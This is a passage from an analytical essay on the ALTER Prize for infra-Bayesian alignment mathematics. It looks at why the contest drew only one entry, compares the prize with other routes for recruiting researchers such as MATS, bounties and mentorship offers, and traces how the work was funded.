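The reply also left out who made the decision. Kosoy may have rejected the entry when choosing finalists, or all four judges may have scored it and reached a total below 12.

The reason for the rejection matters to anyone who wants to continue the work. If a proof had a gap, someone might be able to repair it. If the main theorem was already known, a reference to the earlier proof would save the next person weeks of work. If the theorem was new and correct but too easy, the same approach might lead to a harder one. If the entry proposed a definition, it might have needed only more theorems about that definition.

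Publishing the reasons would also have made the standard clearer to everyone else. The entry could have been the first public example of work below the threshold, and the first work by an outsider to be published with the judges' assessment.

ALTER had some reason to be discreet, because with only one entrant, any criticism would have been of an identifiable person's work. Entrants also have reasons to keep quiet. In an undated comment, Lorxus mentioned "fairly bad experiences" in seeking grants or a research position, but withheld the details because the people who make such decisions read the forum. Lorxus named no organisation, and the comment may have had nothing to do with ALTER.

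But Lorxus had already published the entry under the prize's name, so ALTER could have asked permission to publish a short assessment. A paragraph on the main result and why it was insufficient would have been enough for later researchers to know whether the approach had failed or only stopped too early.

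## Whether the prize brought new researchers to the agenda

ALTER hired nobody through the prize. The people who joined Kosoy's research came by other routes, several of which also disappointed her.

### The other routes

Kosoy had been looking for people since at least 2019, when she was the only person working on the agenda. In *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, she offered beginners about four hours a week of help with subjects from linear algebra to computational complexity. Sixteen people wrote to her and she accepted three, who all dropped out after a few months. She later listed four possible reasons: she was a poor mentor, she had chosen the wrong candidates, nobody suitable had applied, or she was unlucky. The collaborator she was working with by then had not come through this offer.

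The same post included an offer to experienced researchers who could take on open problems "without much guidance". Kosoy kept this offer open after she had enough beginners. Three years later, the prize was aimed at the same kind of researcher.

In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski advertised a job explaining infra-Bayesianism to others. He wrote in *Job Offering* that several people he knew had given up on the existing texts, and he suspected nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but he still could not confidently use the concepts in his own research. A reader later asked whether anyone had been hired and had produced anything, and the reply was "Yes", with no details.

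ALTER itself hired a mathematician to work with Kosoy. In January 2023 it was excited about the potential for progress, but by the middle of the year it considered the hire less successful than it had hoped.

The best result came from MATS, where one of the scholars Kosoy mentored in the winter of 2022–23 went on to a long-term position working on the agenda. This was very probably Gergely Szucs. By the end of 2023, ALTER reported that an independent US project it supported had hired him. David Manheim's update *ALTER Israel* (2024) credits him with the post on quantum mechanics published as Yegreg, and an earlier post by Yegreg lists MATS as the author's affiliation. Szucs left in 2025 to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment, according to ALTER (2025).

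The American project also hired Alexander Appel in 2024, but he was not new to the agenda. He had created infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy and judged the prize.

Wentworth's bounty for a game-theoretic explanation of the theory was a much smaller contest that ran for about a month in spring 2023. He offered $500, and readers added $980. To avoid paying for something useless, he treated his own three-paragraph sketch in *$500 Bounty/Contest* as an entry, and would have paid nobody if no other entry improved on it. No entry did exactly what he had asked for, but he gave 75% of the money, $1,110, to David Matolcsi for his non-technical explanation, according to *Result Of The Bounty/Contest*. Matolcsi had published on the theory before the bounty opened, so it did not bring him to the subject.

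In late 2023 ALTER helped compile a list of people interested in mathematical alignment research. Well over 100 people responded, and ALTER began to put them in touch with one another. Szucs later taught an online course for people with the mathematical skills of a university maths student. *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course* describes it as six weeks of classical learning theory at four hours a week.

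Kosoy tried again in February 2025 with *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. She planned to accept two to four people for three months over the summer, pay them a stipend, speak with them weekly and bring them together for a two-week workshop. She wrote in the comments that interest was "modest". She then cancelled the programme for lack of funding and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS, a separate research fellowship. She mentored one fellow there that year, Matthias Mayer.

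| Date | Route | Known cost | Guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Kosoy's mentoring offer | Not public | About 4 hours a week in total | 16 enquiries, 3 people accepted, all dropped out |
| March 2022 | Job explaining infra-Bayesianism | Not public | Not public | One hire, who produced some work |
| 2022 | ALTER's mathematician | Advertised salary of $60,000–180,000 a year | Less than Kosoy later planned to give | Less successful than hoped |
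| September 2022 – October 2023 | ALTER Prize | $50,000 offered, nothing paid | Comments on proposals, answers to technical questions | One entry, no award, no hire |
| November 2022 – February 2023 | MATS, winter 2022 cohort | Stipends of up to $22,000 per scholar | 1–2 hours a week with a mentor, plus teaching staff | Several pieces of research, one long-term post |
| March–April 2023 | Bounty for an explanation | $1,480 pledged, $1,110 paid | Possible comments on early drafts | One useful explanation |
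| Late 2023 | List of interested people | Not public | Introductions to one another | Well over 100 responses |
| 2023–24 | Later work with MATS scholars | Not public | Weekly group call, detailed comments on drafts | Write-ups on haggling and string machines |
| 2024 | Appel's hire | Not public | Long-standing collaborator | Regret bounds published in 2025 |
| 2025 | Kosoy's mentorship programme | Stipend planned, amount not public | Weekly calls | Modest interest, cancelled |
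| 2025 | PIBBSS fellowship | Not public | Kosoy as mentor | One fellow |

### Who paid

ALTER has not said publicly who funded the prize. In January 2023, ALTER wrote only that it was funding one.

When the contest opened, ALTER's grants included one from the FTX Future Fund. *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, a reference page on the EA Forum, lists the grant as $320,000. After FTX collapsed, ALTER stopped using the grant and kept the money in a separate account, in case it could go to the people FTX had defrauded. Even so, because of the grant, ALTER's bank would not let it receive money from any international organisation, so it could not collect its other grants.

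The prize money probably came from another donor, since ALTER still planned to fund the prize after it had stopped using the FTX grant. But ALTER had spent or committed about a third of that grant before FTX's bankruptcy, and the contest had opened two months earlier, so the $50,000 could have been part of the committed money. ALTER eventually reached a settlement that let it return everything unspent. If that third was of the full $320,000, ALTER returned about $213,000.

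Money from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner of a random draw decides where all of it goes, replaced the FTX money for Kosoy's research. The winner promised enough to fund one researcher, and the American project that hired Szucs took over this funding. The project had no legal status of its own, so an organisation called Ashgro held its money and did its administration.

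At the end of 2023, ALTER also reported a combined award of $339,900, with $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment and $23,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The next large source of funding was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, which supported Kosoy's work through its Safeguarded AI programme. ALTER explained in its update at the end of 2024 that Ashgro held the contract and that ALTER employed Kosoy as a subcontractor to Ashgro. Her group then became a separate organisation, CORAL.

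None of this brought in much money for new researchers. CORAL's team consisted of Kosoy and Appel, and in an undated funding request Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher, but raised nothing. She had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, funded by ARIA, the donor lottery, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Funding has since become more secure. ALTER expects grants from ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Open Philanthropy to support Kosoy and her team until about the end of 2027. But money was only part of the difficulty. In the request, Kosoy wrote that the most likely causes of failure were not finding a suitable researcher, hiring one who proved not skilled enough, and choosing an unproductive research direction.

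### Why so few people entered

ALTER offered $50,000 and received one entry. A short deadline cannot be the reason, since contestants had more than a year, and the size of the prize is not a convincing reason either. In late 2017 the first round of an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew over 40 entries in two months, although the organisers had planned to award only $5,000. They were so pleased that they tripled the amount, according to Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. The third round, which Kosoy's 2018 essay won, had 12 participants, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev.

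The earlier contest accepted work on alignment in general, and an essay could win. The ALTER Prize required a hard theorem or a fruitful new definition, usually in a theory that took months to learn. One reader commented under ALTER's announcement that they were excited about the contest but "far from good enough" to contribute. Demski's difficulties are stronger evidence, because he was a professional researcher in the same field and had good reasons to persist.

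The prerequisites cannot fully explain why people did not enter, because several who had published work on the listed topics by the deadline still did not. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, applicants to Kosoy's stream should have experience proving difficult original theorems and knowledge of topology, functional analysis and the theory of computation. These criteria are close to the prize's, and Kosoy found scholars in more than one cohort.

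People who wanted to work with Kosoy and could pass her selection test had little reason to choose the contest over SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, where she was a mentor. Applications for its winter cohort opened on 24 September 2022, a week after ALTER announced the prize (SERI MATS 2022). The Long-Term Future Fund paid $6,000 for completing a six-week part-time course and $16,000 for two months of full-time research in Berkeley, which came to $50 to $58 an hour at the stated hours. A contestant would have needed a 44% chance of winning the prize to expect the same $22,000, and would have worked without a mentor or peers. A scholar could perhaps have done both, but the rule against anyone "supported by ALTER" left this unclear.

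Readers had warned about the risk before ALTER announced the prize. When someone suggested a bounty instead of Demski's job, another commenter replied that they probably wouldn't do such a long and difficult project for a chance of winning, especially if the result depended on somebody's subjective judgement. The ALTER Prize had all of these features. The suggested alternative was to pay bounties for pieces of work that take a couple of weeks, then offer jobs to whoever did them well. A mathematician who had once been excited about this kind of research wrote that they had given up on the texts and could no longer tell whether the theory was worth their time, but thought good pay might attract undecided people.

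But removing the financial risk was not enough in 2025. Kosoy's mentorship programme offered a stipend, a weekly call and a list of projects, and interest was still modest. This is the best evidence that few people were suitable, because the programme removed three of the supposed obstacles and kept the mathematical requirements. The evidence is not conclusive, because applicants had to take a mathematics test for a programme whose funding was still uncertain. Kosoy asked people who had decided against applying to tell her why. The only direct public answer came from someone who had wanted to attend the learning theory course first, and had thought the course and the programme might be connected.

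The list of well over 100 people is only weak evidence of a larger pool of potential researchers, because joining took only a form and the subject was mathematical alignment in general. Most of them may have had no interest in infra-Bayesianism, or may not have known enough mathematics to prove a new theorem about it.

The lack of a fixed problem probably discouraged some people. In 2025 a reader asked to see the project list before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added examples. MATS also had mentors choose the scholars' initial directions. But Wentworth described precisely what he wanted and gave a sample, and nobody delivered it. He still got something valuable because he could reward work that only partly met the brief. ALTER's rules had no provision for rewarding promising work that fell short.

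The exclusion of insiders affected only a few people. Because the contest drew only one entry, even two more would have changed the total substantially, and Appel alone published work during the contest that looked eligible. But admitting insiders would have made no difference to recruitment, since ALTER already knew them.

It is harder to judge whether publicity for the prize reached new researchers. Kosoy announced it on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and ten days later somebody mentioned it under a newsletter's list of prizes. Her long article on the agenda linked to it again in April 2023, so anyone who followed her work had several chances to hear about it. However, the typical applicant she described in 2025 was a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, and most such people do not read these forums. News could reach them in other ways. For example,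 Morgan Rogers shared Demski's job advertisement on a chat forum for category theorists, in a thread called *Infrabayesianism* (Rogers, 2022). There is no sign of a similar notice for the prize, though one would be easy to miss.

Weak publicity also makes the 2025 result less informative, because Kosoy advertised that programme on LessWrong too. Perhaps there are plenty of suitable mathematicians and neither offer reached them. AISI's Alignment Project, a much larger funding programme, gives some support to this idea. Its first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and learning theory was among the fields of the 60 projects it funded. These researchers applied for money upfront, and AISI was open to many approaches, so many of them might not have learned infra-Bayesianism for a possible $50,000. But they show that academics outside the forums will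 work on alignment for a suitable offer.

The most plausible explanation is that few people could do the mathematics, and most of those who could were able to get money or guidance elsewhere without the risk of getting nothing. Better publicity outside the forums might have brought in more people, but nobody tried it on a large enough scale to show how many.

One contest without a comparison group cannot settle the question. ALTER never ran a second version with a fixed conjecture, a guaranteed payment or a mentor, and the other routes differed from the prize in several of these respects at once. The prize may also have had unrecorded effects. For example, someone could have read the announcement, started learning the theory and applied to MATS a month later instead of entering. ALTER could easily have looked for such cases by asking the people on its list whether they had heard of the prize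 and why they did not enter.

### How much guidance researchers needed

Kosoy had wanted the prize to find researchers who needed little guidance. But ALTER's first hire had been disappointing, and while the contest was still open, she was already planning to give future researchers more guidance.

ALTER did not explain what had gone wrong. If it had chosen the wrong person, a prize made sense, since a winner would already have produced a hard result alone. But the prize repeated the mistake if a capable person had received too little support, because entrants would get even less. ALTER's other comments suggest that lack of support was at least part of the problem. It was considering how to manage researchers better, and it called the role of research manager critical but had no money to fill it.

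More of Kosoy's time might not have been enough. In 2019 she set aside four hours a week, or 80 minutes for each of the three people she accepted if she divided it equally. MATS mentors spent a similar amount of time with their scholars, one to two hours a week, but the results were very different. MATS also offered a stipend, a group of other scholars, teaching staff and a fixed end date, and it used difficult mathematical questions to select people. The 2019 offer mentioned no payment, and Kosoy chose candidates from short emailed introductions. There were too few people to tell which of these differences mattered most.

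Kosoy's 2025 plan copied much of the MATS model. A typical participant would write a fuller and more rigorous account of an existing idea, and perhaps prove some basic results about it. Those who did outstanding work would become the main candidates for grants or long-term posts. Applicants still needed to have proved original theorems somewhere, but they did not have to produce a major result in an unfamiliar theory before she would consider hiring them, as the prize had required.
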